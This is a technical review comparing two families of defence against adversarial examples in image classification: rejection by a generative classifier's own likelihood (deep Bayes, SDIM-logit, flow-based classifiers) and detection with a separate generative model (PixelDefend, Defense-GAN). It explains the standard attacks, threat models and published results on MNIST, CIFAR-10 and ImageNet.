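# Comparing likelihood rejection with generative-model detection as defences against adversarial examples

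## Adversarial examples, generative models and the option to refuse

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Two families of defence use generative models, which describe how the data arise. Likelihood rejection uses a generative model as the classifier and refuses any input to which the model gives too low a likelihood. Generative-model detection keeps an ordinary classifier and adds a separately trained generative model, whose score flags inputs that look manipulated. Both leave some inputs unlabelled and rest on the same conjecture about where adversarial examples lie.

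### Small changes, wrong labels

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that the image-recognition network GoogLeNet labelled correctly and moved its pixel values up or down by 0.007. On the network's input scale, that is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and it is too small for a viewer to notice. A later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), reprints the picture with its labels, which were "panda" before the change and "gibbon" after it.

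Such a small change can matter because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a unit in the network adds up n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. This shift grows with n, even though no value moves by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, not because they are too irregular, as others had supposed.

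The largest change an attacker may make is the perturbation budget, ε, and it means nothing without a norm, that is, a rule for measuring the size of a change. Two norms dominate this literature. Writing x for the original image and x′ for the altered one:

- ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|. The attacker may alter every pixel, each by at most ε.
- ℓ2 distance is ordinary Euclidean length, √Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)². The attacker may spend the budget on a few large changes or on many small ones.

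Budgets in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms do not convert into each other. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values (three per pixel). If an attacker changes all of them by 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to full brightness, the ℓ2 length of the change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. But an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 would also let the attacker switch one value from 0 to 1, which an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 forbids. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither norm matches human eyesight exactly.

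Most of the experiments use one of two small datasets. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as trucks, frogs and aeroplanes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual ℓ∞ budgets are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The MNIST budget can be much larger because nearly all the pixels are black or white and a digit stays readable under heavy alteration. Even for MNIST, a budget above 0.5 would be too large, because an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey.

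### The two standard attacks

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the most damaging point inside a fixed budget. It starts at a random point within ε of the image and computes the gradient of the classifier's loss, a number that is large when the correct label gets a low probability. It then moves every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. If the result lies outside the budget, the attack moves it back to the nearest permitted point, and the cycle repeats:

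x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

Here L is the loss, θ the network's parameters, y the correct label and Π the projection back into the budget. The panda image came from this method's predecessor, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε.

A defence's measured robustness depends heavily on the number of steps in the attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, a defence known as adversarial training. Its clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images it labelled correctly, was 87.3%. With the same budget for each attack, the network's accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

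The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. Instead of fixing a budget, it looks for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen wrong label t, by minimising

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The Z values are logits, the raw class scores that the network computes before turning them into probabilities. The function f stays positive as long as another class outscores t. A binary search finds a constant c that balances the two terms, and with a larger κ the mistake must be more confident. The attack returns a distance, whereas PGD yields a success rate at a stated budget, so putting both in one table requires a conversion. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) converted by clipping the Carlini-Wagner images to the budget, which can undo part of the change that made the attack work.

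### Discriminative and generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier is discriminative, meaning that it learns p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input x, but not which inputs are plausible. Its probabilities must add up to one over the known classes, whatever the input. Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, and it gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those answers.

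A generative classifier learns p(x|y) instead, a model of what the inputs of each class look like, and obtains the label by Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x), with p(x) = Σ p(x|y) p(y) over all classes

The prior p(y) is the share of each class in the data. The classifier picks the label with the largest p(x|y) p(y). Summing these products over all labels gives p(x), the likelihood of the input, which is the probability (or probability density, for continuous data) that the model assigns to that exact image. A discriminative classifier does not compute p(x).

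Image likelihoods are extremely small, so people quote them as logarithms, often in bits per dimension (bits per pixel value). *Deep Generative Modelling*, a review by Bond-Taylor, Leach and colleagues (2021), lists 3.00 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 for PixelRNN, an early image model. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the total is about 9,200 bits, which gives a normal image a probability of roughly one in 2⁹²⁰⁰. This number is informative only when compared with the likelihoods of other images.

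Generative models differ in how much of the likelihood they make available.

- Autoregressive models, such as PixelRNN and PixelCNN, predict each pixel value from the ones before it and multiply the conditional probabilities together, which gives an exact likelihood.
- Normalizing flows turn simple random noise into an image through a reversible function, and since one can run the function backwards and account for how much it stretches space, they too give an exact likelihood, though Bond-Taylor and colleagues class some variants (FFJORD, Residual Flow) as approximate.
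- Variational autoencoders (VAEs) generate an image from a short hidden code, and because nobody can sum over all possible codes, they give only a lower bound on the likelihood.
- Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train a generator against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones; they produce samples and give no likelihood.
- Diffusion models learn to reverse a process that gradually turns data into noise, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe it, and their usual training objective gives a lower bound.

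One can replace a diffusion model's random denoising process with a deterministic one, the probability-flow ODE, that passes through the same distributions. *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (2025) derives an exact likelihood from this ODE. In practice, however, a numerical solver has to approximate the ODE's solution, and Bond-Taylor and colleagues list the continuous-time diffusion model as approximate in their table.

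The difference between a likelihood and a lower bound on it matters in practice for a defence that thresholds likelihoods. A lower bound can be very loose, according to *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021), so an image whose bound falls below the threshold may have a true likelihood well above it. The looseness may also vary from image to image.

### The off-manifold conjecture

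Almost every possible grid of pixel values looks like static. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, which researchers picture as a thin curved surface called the data manifold. The off-manifold conjecture holds that adversarial examples lie away from this surface. On this view, the attacker's change looks small but moves the image into a region with no training examples, where the classifier's output is arbitrary. If this is right, a good model of the data should detect that the image is off the manifold even when the classifier does not.

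Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, illustrate the consequence with a picture of a cat that an attacker alters until the classifier labels it "dog". Under a perfect generative model, the joint probability p(x, "dog") will be unusually low for that picture, unless the picture really is ambiguous. The argument depends heavily on the model being perfect, since a trained model only approximates the data distribution and an attacker can search for places where the approximation is poor.

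Early evidence was mixed. Song and colleagues trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images and found that it typically gave adversarial images likelihoods several orders of magnitude lower than those of normal images, even though it had no information about the attacks or the targeted classifier. Random noise also lowered the likelihood, but it reduced the classifier's accuracy far less. A low likelihood therefore suggests that something has disturbed the image, but not necessarily that the label is wrong.

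Goodfellow and colleagues had already tested the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that can classify digits by itself. Its error rate was 0.88% on clean MNIST images and 97.5% on adversarial ones with a perturbation budget of 0.25. This shows that being generative is not enough to make a model robust, but the experiment counted wrong labels and did not let the model refuse, so it did not test whether a likelihood threshold would help. Gilmer and colleagues challenged the threshold idea more directly in 2018, using an artificial task of classifying points on spheres to dispute that adversarial examples must lie off the data manifold.

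### Rejection and detection are the same operation

Papers on generative classifiers tend to speak of rejecting inputs, and papers on add-on models of detecting attacks. Formally there is no difference. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines a detector as a classifier with one extra output, ⊥, which means "no label". Any classifier f, together with any score s and threshold τ, makes one:

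g(x) = f(x) if s(x) ≥ τ, and g(x) = ⊥ otherwise

If the defender sets the threshold τ at the fifth percentile of the scores of clean images, the defence will refuse about 5% of clean images, which is its false-positive rate. Raising τ stops more attacks but also refuses more clean images. A defence that refuses everything never gives a wrong label, which is why Tramèr counts the refusal of a clean input as an error.

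The defences differ in where the score s comes from. It may be a likelihood or some other quantity, and, independently, the generative model used to compute it may be the classifier itself or a separate model.

| | The generative model is the classifier | The generative model is separate |
|---|---|---|
| **The score is a likelihood** | Low p(x), or low p(x, y) for the predicted label (Li and colleagues) | Low p(x) under a PixelCNN (Song and colleagues) |
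| **The score is something else** | Output probabilities unlike those usual for the predicted class (Li and colleagues) | Reconstruction error: the distance between an input and an autoencoder's copy of it |

PixelDefend's detector, in the top right cell, belongs with generative-model detection because its likelihood comes from a PixelCNN that plays no part in choosing the label. The classification is awkward because the detector rejects images of low likelihood, so "likelihood rejection" would also describe it well in ordinary English.

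Sorting defences by model rather than by score makes sense because the model determines what an attacker has to do. A generative classifier computes both the label and the refusal from the same quantities p(x, y), so changing one tends to change the other. With a separate model, the attacker has to fool two functions that may respond to quite different features of the image. Li and colleagues consider this a weakness, since the separate model can miss an attack that exploits the classifier's features. An advantage of the separate model is that a defender can add it to a classifier already in use without changing the labels of accepted images.

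### What the attacker knows, and why results are hard to compare

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, wants and may change. For defences with a detector, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that the detector exists and attacks only the classifier (a detector-unaware attack). A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its parameters and tries to fool the classifier and the detector at once (an adaptive attack). A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters, and so builds a substitute to practise on. Surviving a detector-unaware attack is a minimum requirement for a defence, because an attacker who learns of the detector can do at least as well.

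Published results for the two families are rarely directly comparable. Li and colleagues tested their generative classifiers on MNIST and on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, aeroplanes against frogs, and reported the share of successful attacks that the detector caught at a false-positive rate of 5%. Song and colleagues used all ten CIFAR-10 classes, protected a standard network with 92% clean accuracy, set the perturbation budget at 8/255, and plotted detection against false positives over a range of thresholds. In both papers' detection experiments, the attacks targeted only the classifier. A higher number in either paper could reflect an easier task, a looser threshold, a smaller budget or a weaker attack just as well as a better defence. Research on ordinary classifiers has long used adversarial training as a baseline for judging new claims, but Tramèr observed in 2021 that research on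 detectors had no equivalent.

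## Rejecting inputs by a generative classifier's own likelihood

The main example of likelihood rejection is deep Bayes, a family of generative classifiers that Li and colleagues developed from naive Bayes. Naive Bayes treats all pixels as independent once the class is known, which is badly wrong for images. Deep Bayes replaces this assumption with a variational autoencoder, in which a short hidden code z captures what the pixels have in common, such as the slant of a handwritten digit.

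### From hidden codes to a label

The model is a joint distribution over the image x, its label y and the code z. Li and colleagues tried four generative ways of arranging the three, and discriminative versions for comparison. Two of the generative arrangements are enough to follow the results:

- GFZ: p(x, z, y) = p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z, y). The image depends on both the code and the label.
- GBZ: p(x, z, y) = p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z). The image depends on the code alone, which makes the code a bottleneck.

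To classify an image, the program needs log p(x, y) for every possible label, which deep Bayes estimates by importance sampling. For each class c, the procedure is:

1. An encoder network, q(z|x, y_c), proposes K codes that could plausibly have produced x if its label were c.
2. For each code, the program computes p(x, z, y_c) and divides it by the probability with which the encoder proposed that code. The division corrects for the encoder's preference for some codes over others.
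3. The program averages the K ratios and takes the logarithm.

ℓ_c = log [ (1/K) Σₖ p(x, zₖ, y_c) / q(zₖ|x, y_c) ] ≈ log p(x, y_c)

The experiments used K = 10, so a ten-class problem takes 100 codes per image. The average of the ratios estimates the likelihood correctly in expectation, but the rejection rules use its logarithm, which tends to be too low and varies a little from one draw of codes to the next.

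A softmax turns these values into label probabilities, p(y_c|x) = exp(ℓ_c) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ). Only the differences between the values affect the result. If ℓ is −1,000 for "aeroplane" and −1,005 for "frog", the softmax gives "aeroplane" a probability of 99.3%. Values of −3,000 and −3,005 would give the same probability, although the likelihood of the image would be lower by a factor of e²⁰⁰⁰. The rejection rules use the overall level of the values, which the softmax discards.

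### Three rules for refusing

Write F(x) for the label that the classifier picks. Li and colleagues propose three rules:

- **Marginal:** refuse x if −log p(x) > δ, where p(x) is the sum of the joint probabilities p(x, y_c) over all classes.
- **Logit:** refuse x if −log p(x, F(x)) > δ_F(x), with a separate threshold for each predicted class.
- **Divergence:** refuse x if D( p̄_c ‖ p(x) ) > δ_c, where c = F(x), the bold **p**(x) of the original notation is here the vector of label probabilities, p̄_c is the average of that vector over training images of class c, and D measures how far apart two such vectors are. When D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the rule is called KL detection.

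Each threshold has the form δ = d̄ + ασ, where d̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the score on clean training data, and α sets how strict the rule is. For the logit and divergence rules, d̄ and σ are computed separately for each class.

As an invented example, suppose five training images of aeroplanes have scores −log p(x, "aeroplane") of 960, 980, 1,000, 1,020 and 1,040. The mean is 1,000 and the standard deviation is √800, or about 28.3. With α = 1.645, which would refuse 5% of clean images if the scores followed a bell curve, the threshold is 1,000 + 1.645 × 28.3, or about 1,047. Suppose the frogs have a mean of 1,200 and a standard deviation of 50, which puts their threshold at about 1,282. The logit rule will refuse an image with a score of 1,100 if the classifier labels it "aeroplane", but accept it if the label is "frog". A marginal threshold computed from equal numbers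 of both classes would be about 1,280, so the marginal rule would accept the image under either label.

The class-specific thresholds account for almost all of the difference between the marginal and logit rules. Since F(x) is the label with the largest joint probability, p(x, F(x)) is at least p(x) divided by the number of classes. The two scores can therefore differ by at most log 10 (about 2.3) with ten classes, or log 2 (about 0.7) with two, which is small when the scores are in the hundreds or thousands.

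The divergence rule uses only output probabilities, which ordinary classifiers also produce, so it does not need a generative model. Li and colleagues also applied it to discriminative networks. A high detection rate for this rule is therefore not evidence that attacks can be detected from likelihoods.

An artificial task with two classes of points scattered around two crossing rings shows how the rules differ. The marginal rule rejects points far from both rings. The logit rule also rejects points that are off the ring of their predicted class. The divergence rule does not account for distance from the rings, but when the measure D is total variation, it rejects points near the crossings, where the label is ambiguous.

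### The case for a single model

Li and colleagues give three reasons for using one model as both classifier and detector. First, both parts use the same representation of the data manifold. Second, the logits have a definite meaning, log p(x, y), unlike those of an ordinary network. Third, computing the label already produces the likelihoods, so rejection requires no extra model.

They expect that, with an accurate model, the logit rule will accept wrong labels only for ambiguous images, which the divergence rule is meant to catch. But the same model is used to label inputs and to reject them, so if it wrongly assigns a high p(x, "dog") to an altered picture of a cat, that error both produces the wrong label and gets it accepted.

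### Results against attacks that ignore the detector

In the main experiments, the attacker had full access to the classifier but no knowledge of the detector. On MNIST, Li and colleagues attacked all 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-binary, the two-class task of telling aeroplanes from frogs, they attacked the 1,577 test images that every model had labelled correctly. They did not use the full ten-class CIFAR-10 at this stage because GFZ and a related model labelled fewer than half of its clean images correctly.

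In a third set of experiments, on all ten classes, they gave the generative classifier features from VGG16, an ordinary image-recognition network that others had trained. The classifier then models the likelihood of the features rather than the pixels, and its accuracy on clean images is about 90%.

The table shows results for GBZ, generally the most robust of the four generative models, under 40 steps of PGD. Detection rates are the share of successful attacks that were detected, using thresholds that reject 5% of clean training images. The last column roughly estimates the undetected success rate by multiplying the share of images that were misclassified by the share of those that the logit rule missed.

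| Task | ε (ℓ∞) | Accuracy under attack | Marginal detection | Logit detection | KL detection | Mislabelled and accepted (logit rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 85.1% | 33.7% | 52.2% | 90.0% | 7% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 57.4% | 50.3% | 66.3% | 91.5% | 14% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 32.5% | 84.4% | 91.5% | 91.5% | 6% |
| CIFAR-binary | 0.05 | 83.9% | 12.8% | 17.4% | 40.2% | 13% |
| CIFAR-binary | 0.1 | 67.4% | 14.3% | 17.0% | 37.1% | 27% |
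| CIFAR-binary | 0.2 | 52.8% | 43.1% | 44.3% | 33.2% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 features | 0.01 | 61.1% | 19.2% | 20.1% | 90.3% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 features | 0.02 | 38.3% | 60.3% | 60.3% | 93.1% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 features | 0.05 | 24.2% | 96.7% | 96.8% | 97.7% | 2% |

On MNIST, larger changes fooled the classifier more often but were also easier to detect. Li and colleagues concluded that the attacks had failed to find images near the manifold that fool both the classifier and the detector. The last column weakens that conclusion, because a budget of 0.3 also permits every smaller change. An attacker with that budget could stop at 0.2 and get 14% of the images mislabelled and accepted, instead of 6%. The effect is even larger with VGG16 features. Detection is 97% at ε = 0.05, but an attacker with that budget could use a change of 0.01 and have about 31% of the images mislabelled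 and accepted (including some that the classifier gets wrong without any attack).

The likelihood rules did worst on CIFAR-binary. At ε = 0.1, about three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, the changes are visible to a person. Yet the logit rule rejected only 17.0% of the successful attacks on GBZ and 8.2% of those on GFZ, compared with 5% of clean training images. GFZ's accuracy under the attack was 21.7%, so roughly 72% of the attacked images were both mislabelled and accepted. The generative classifiers were still more robust than their discriminative counterparts, which fell to about 1% accuracy or less under the same attack.

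Li and colleagues blame the poor detection on the form of the likelihood. Their pixel models score an image by the squared difference between each pixel and its predicted value, which is a poor measure of how natural a photograph looks. They switched to VGG16 features because distances between these agree better with human judgements of similarity. Detection improved, but they warn that an attacker might still find a small change that brings the features close to those of the wrong class.

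KL detection looks much better in the table, except on CIFAR-binary, but part of its success comes from how the attacks work, most clearly with the Carlini-Wagner attack. Li and colleagues ran that attack with the confidence parameter κ at zero, so it stopped as soon as the wrong class was barely ahead. Such near-ties are unusual among clean images, and KL detection caught at least 85% of those the attack produced on MNIST for every classifier, generative or not. With the attack's weighting constant c at 10, the logit rule caught only 26.2% of the successful attacks on GBZ, and the marginal rule 10.8%. A larger κ would probably remove much of KL detection's advantage. Many of the images that fooled the generative classifiers also looked ambiguous, such as a 4 that had come to resemble a 9, and rejecting these is arguably right.

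A defence can also look strong because the gradients that guide the attack are uninformative, which is called gradient masking. If gradient masking explained the results here, attacks that do not use the classifier's gradients should do better. Li and colleagues tried SPSA, which estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs, and attacks built on substitute networks. All were weaker than attacks that used the classifier's gradients. For GBZ on MNIST at ε = 0.3, accuracy was 29.7% under PGD and 79.0% under SPSA, on a sample of 1,000 images. This is good evidence against simple gradient masking, but it does not show that the PGD attack was as strong as it could be.

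There are two reasons to think the PGD attack was weaker than it could have been. Each step was 0.01, as large as the entire smallest perturbation budget used on the CIFAR images, so the search was crude. The attack also ignored the randomness of the hidden codes. An attack in the appendix that accounted for this randomness reduced GBZ's accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.2 from 57.4% to 35.5%. However, the logit rule caught 90.7% of these attacks, up from 66.3%, so fewer wrong labels got through overall. The appendix also tests an attack on the classifier and detector together, and other researchers later broke the defence.

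### A generative classifier on top of an ordinary network

Wang (2020), in *Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier*, avoids the low clean accuracy of fully generative models by starting from a discriminative network that is already trained. The method, SDIM-logit, leaves that network unchanged and passes its logits to a small encoder. Each class has a Gaussian distribution over the encoder's outputs. Training raises the density of the correct class, lowers the densities of the others and preserves as much information about the logits as possible. The label y* is the class with the highest density, and the rule is:

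accept y* if log p(x|y*) ≥ δ_y*, and refuse otherwise

Wang's rule resembles the logit rule of deep Bayes, but the density describes the encoded logits, even though the notation refers to the image x. Wang also sets the threshold for each class at the 1st or 2nd percentile of the log-likelihoods of its correctly classified training images, rather than using a mean and a standard deviation, so the threshold does not assume a normal distribution.

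Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed. For a ResNet-18 base network, it went from 95.16% to 95.01%, with about 12,000 extra parameters. The 1st-percentile threshold, which rejects about 1% of correctly classified training images, rejected 4.10% of the clean test images, and accuracy on the rest was 95.64%. The 2nd-percentile threshold rejected 6.28%. The 5% false-positive rate in the deep Bayes experiments was also set on training data, so the rate on new images may have been higher.

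SDIM-logit also refuses inputs that are not attacks. On CIFAR10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur and other common corruptions, the ResNet-18 version refused 40.52% of the images on average at the more lenient 1st-percentile threshold. Accuracy rose from 73.69% on all the corrupted images to 89.18% on those it accepted. It also refused 98.40% of images from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers that contains none of the CIFAR-10 classes.

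Wang generated adversarial examples with 40 steps of PGD at ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255, and found that the rejection rate rose with the budget. Wang contrasts these results with deep Bayes's detection rates of below 50% on CIFAR-binary. However, the two experiments differ in task, budget and threshold, so the contrast is weak evidence about which rule is better.

Another weakness of SDIM-logit is that its encoder receives only the logits, which for CIFAR-10 are ten numbers. If an attacker alters a picture of a frog until its logits match those of a typical aeroplane picture, SDIM-logit must give both pictures the same label and score, so no threshold can separate them. Deep Bayes on pixels does not have this limitation, because its likelihood depends on the whole image.

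### Two thresholds instead of one

All the likelihood rules so far reject an image only when its likelihood is too low. But generative models sometimes assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to their training images. Li and colleagues mention this problem and suggest a second threshold to reject inputs with suspiciously high likelihoods, but leave it to future work.

In 2021, Mackowiak, Ardizzone and colleagues, in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, tested a rule of this kind on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their classifier is a normalizing flow f that maps an image to a point in a latent space, where each class y has a Gaussian distribution around a centre μ_y:

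log p(x|y) = log N( f(x); μ_y, I ) + log |det J(x)|

J is the matrix of derivatives of f, and its determinant measures how much the flow stretches or compresses space around x. This second term is the same for every class, so it does not affect the label, which is the class with the nearest centre when classes are equally common. It does affect p(x), and hence the decision to refuse.

The second threshold comes from the typicality test, which Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019. The test asks whether the log-likelihood of an image is close to the values that are usual for training images, and refuses the image if not:

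refuse x if | log p(x) − m | > t, where m is the mean log-likelihood of the training images

The appendix to *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* modifies the test because, on ImageNet, the log-likelihoods are so skewed that thresholds at equal distances from the mean cut off very unequal shares of the training images. The modified test rejects an equal share from each tail, so for a false-positive rate of 5%, it rejects the 2.5% of training images with the lowest likelihoods and the 2.5% with the highest.

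If the classifier also rejects inputs with unusually high likelihoods but keeps the same overall false-positive rate, the lower threshold moves from the 5th percentile to the 2.5th. Some low-likelihood images that the one-sided rule would have rejected then pass.

Mackowiak and colleagues attacked 200 test images with the Carlini-Wagner method, using a randomly chosen target class for each. The attack did not take the detector into account. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 50%. They trained several models with different values of β, a weight that sets how much the training favours correct labels over an accurate model of the images. The results below are for the weakest confidence requirement, κ = 0.01.

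| β | Clean accuracy | AUC, low likelihoods only | AUC, both tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3% | 93.9% | 91.7% |
| 2 | 71.7% | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 48.2% | 49.9% |
| 8 | 74.6% | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| 16 | 75.5% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| 32 | 76.2% | 76.2% | 77.6% |

The second threshold changed the AUC by less than three percentage points in either direction, whereas the choice of β changed it by more than forty. The model that fitted the images best (β = 1) gave the best detection but the lowest clean accuracy, about ten points below a standard ResNet-50. The trade-off between detection and clean accuracy was not steady, because detection fell to chance at β = 4 and then recovered. With only 200 images, small differences between neighbouring rows mean little, but sampling is unlikely to explain a swing this large. The attack succeeded against every model in the table, though it needed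 changes about twice as large for the β = 1 model as for the ResNet-50.

### Likelihood rules in recent work

Recent papers use likelihood rules mainly to find unfamiliar inputs in settings without an attacker. *SAFe* (2026), for example, labels the parts of an image with class-conditional flows and uses their marginal likelihood as an anomaly score. It combines three flows whose likelihoods are on different scales, so it first rescales each set of scores with statistics from validation data. *Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise obtains class predictions from a flow by Bayes' rule and treats a low likelihood as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

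Misleadingly high likelihoods remain a problem. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) tries to lower the likelihoods of unfamiliar inputs by perturbing each input before scoring it by likelihood, more strongly if it appears unfamiliar. *FlowGuard* (2026) uses a separately trained flow to recognise queries from people trying to copy an intrusion-detection model. It refuses queries in the lower tail of the likelihoods, but only after checking on the data at hand that low likelihoods indicate suspicious queries.

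*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) presents a rejection rule that does address adversarial examples. The rule replaces the likelihood with distances between images in a network's latent space, and fits a statistical distribution to the smallest distances between examples of different classes. For adversarial examples made from training images, the resulting theorem guarantees with a chosen probability that either the classifier abstains or the attacker's change exceeds a certain size. The guarantee requires a known limit on how fast the latent representation can change as the image changes, which none of the deep Bayes rules requires.

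## Detecting attacks with a separately trained generative model

A separate generative model does not have to classify anything, so developers can choose from more kinds of model than they could for a generative classifier. Researchers have built detection scores from an image's likelihood, a generator's closest copy of the image, detectors trained for single classes, and the direction of change that would make the image more likely.

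### Ranking an image by its likelihood

Song and colleagues used their PixelCNN to rank each new image x among the N training images. The rank gives a p-value:

p = (1 + number of training images whose likelihood is at most that of x) / (N + 1)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If 499 of them are no more likely than x, the p-value is 500/50,001, or about 0.01. The p-value adds no information to the likelihood, but it puts the threshold on a convenient scale. If new clean images resemble the training images, their p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.05 rejects about 5% of them.

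A model that has memorised its training images gives them higher likelihoods than it gives new ones. Clean test images would then get low p-values instead of evenly spread ones, and the system would reject too many of them. Song and colleagues checked for this and found that the p-values of the CIFAR-10 test images were spread almost evenly.

The p-values worked best against random noise, the one-step gradient attack and its iterative version, which all tend to make larger changes. They worked less well against the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, which both search for a minimal change, although the p-values for these attacks still differed clearly from those for clean images. Song and colleagues also noted that the PixelCNN easily detects changes that lower the likelihood, but not changes that raise it.

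The same PixelCNN can repair an image, and the name PixelDefend strictly refers to this repair. Ideally, the program would find the most likely image x* within a distance ε_defend of the input:

maximise p(x*) subject to max |x*ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε_defend

An exact solution is infeasible to compute, and a standard gradient-based optimiser lowered the likelihood from most starting points. PixelDefend instead goes through the image one pixel value at a time, replacing each with the most probable value in the permitted range, given the values already repaired. With ε_defend at 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, a value of 100 can become anything from 84 to 116. The classifier then labels the repaired image.

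For an ordinary ResNet on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255, repair raised accuracy under the most damaging of the attacks from 0% to 46% but lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 85%. Song and colleagues got the best results, 70% under attack and 90% on clean images, by training a network on one-step adversarial examples and repairing only images whose likelihood looked suspicious. They set the likelihood threshold using knowledge of the possible attacks, so this version was no longer independent of the attack.

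Repairing an image also makes an attack harder to detect. After repair, the p-values of Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool images were barely distinguishable from those of normal images. A system that both detects and repairs therefore has to compute the p-value before repair, because an image that is still mislabelled afterwards will look more normal than it did originally.

Song and colleagues tried to attack the complete repair system. They spent about ten hours generating 100 images, none of which fooled it, and found that the gradients vanished over the long chain of pixel-by-pixel steps. The attack's failure is weak evidence of robustness, since gradient masking would produce the same result. They did not try a similar attack on the p-value detector, which other researchers later attacked directly.

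### Measuring how closely a generator can copy the image

A GAN has no likelihood to threshold, but its generator G can produce only a limited range of images. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, measure how far an input x lies from that range:

1. The program draws several random codes z.
2. From each code, it takes a fixed number of gradient-descent steps that reduce the squared error ‖G(z) − x‖².
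3. It keeps the code z* with the smallest error.
4. It flags x as an attack if ‖G(z*) − x‖² > θ.

As with PixelDefend, the same computation can also repair the input if the classifier labels the copy G(z*) instead of x. MagNet, an earlier defence, produced its copy with a single pass through an autoencoder. Defense-GAN searches for the copy instead, and its false-positive rate depends largely on how well the search works.

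The squared error has many local minima. A search for a handwritten 4 may get stuck at a code that produces a 9, which leaves a large error even though nobody has altered the image. The defender must then either refuse the clean image or raise θ and let more attacks through. Restarting the search helps because only one attempt has to succeed. On MNIST, a classifier trained on original images labelled only 64.4% of clean images correctly when given copies from a single 100-step search, but 97.5% when given the best copy from twenty searches. These figures don't measure false positives, but they show how often a short search misses a good copy. In the detection experiments, Samangouei and colleagues also found that the number of restarts greatly affected both true and false positives.

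The accuracy of the same classifier with ten restarts shows a drawback of longer searches. The attacked images in the table come from the one-step attack at ε = 0.3.

| Steps per search | Accuracy on copies of clean images | Accuracy on copies of attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 91.4% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 95.6% | 89.1% |
| 400 | 98.1% | 93.1% |
| 1,600 | 99.7% | 90.1% |

After several hundred steps, the generator also begins to reproduce parts of the attacker's change. A longer search therefore reduces the error for both clean and attacked images, so a defender who changes the number of steps has to choose θ again. Detection still worked best with many steps and many restarts.

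Small changes are hard to detect because they may add little to the reconstruction error. If the generator can reproduce the clean image exactly, the attacked image differs from that copy only by the attacker's change. Its smallest squared error is therefore at most 784ε² for a 784-pixel MNIST image, which is about 70.6 at ε = 0.3 but only 7.8 at ε = 0.1. A clean image that the generator copies imperfectly can easily have an error of similar size. Samangouei and colleagues found that attacks with very small budgets were difficult to detect at low false-positive rates.

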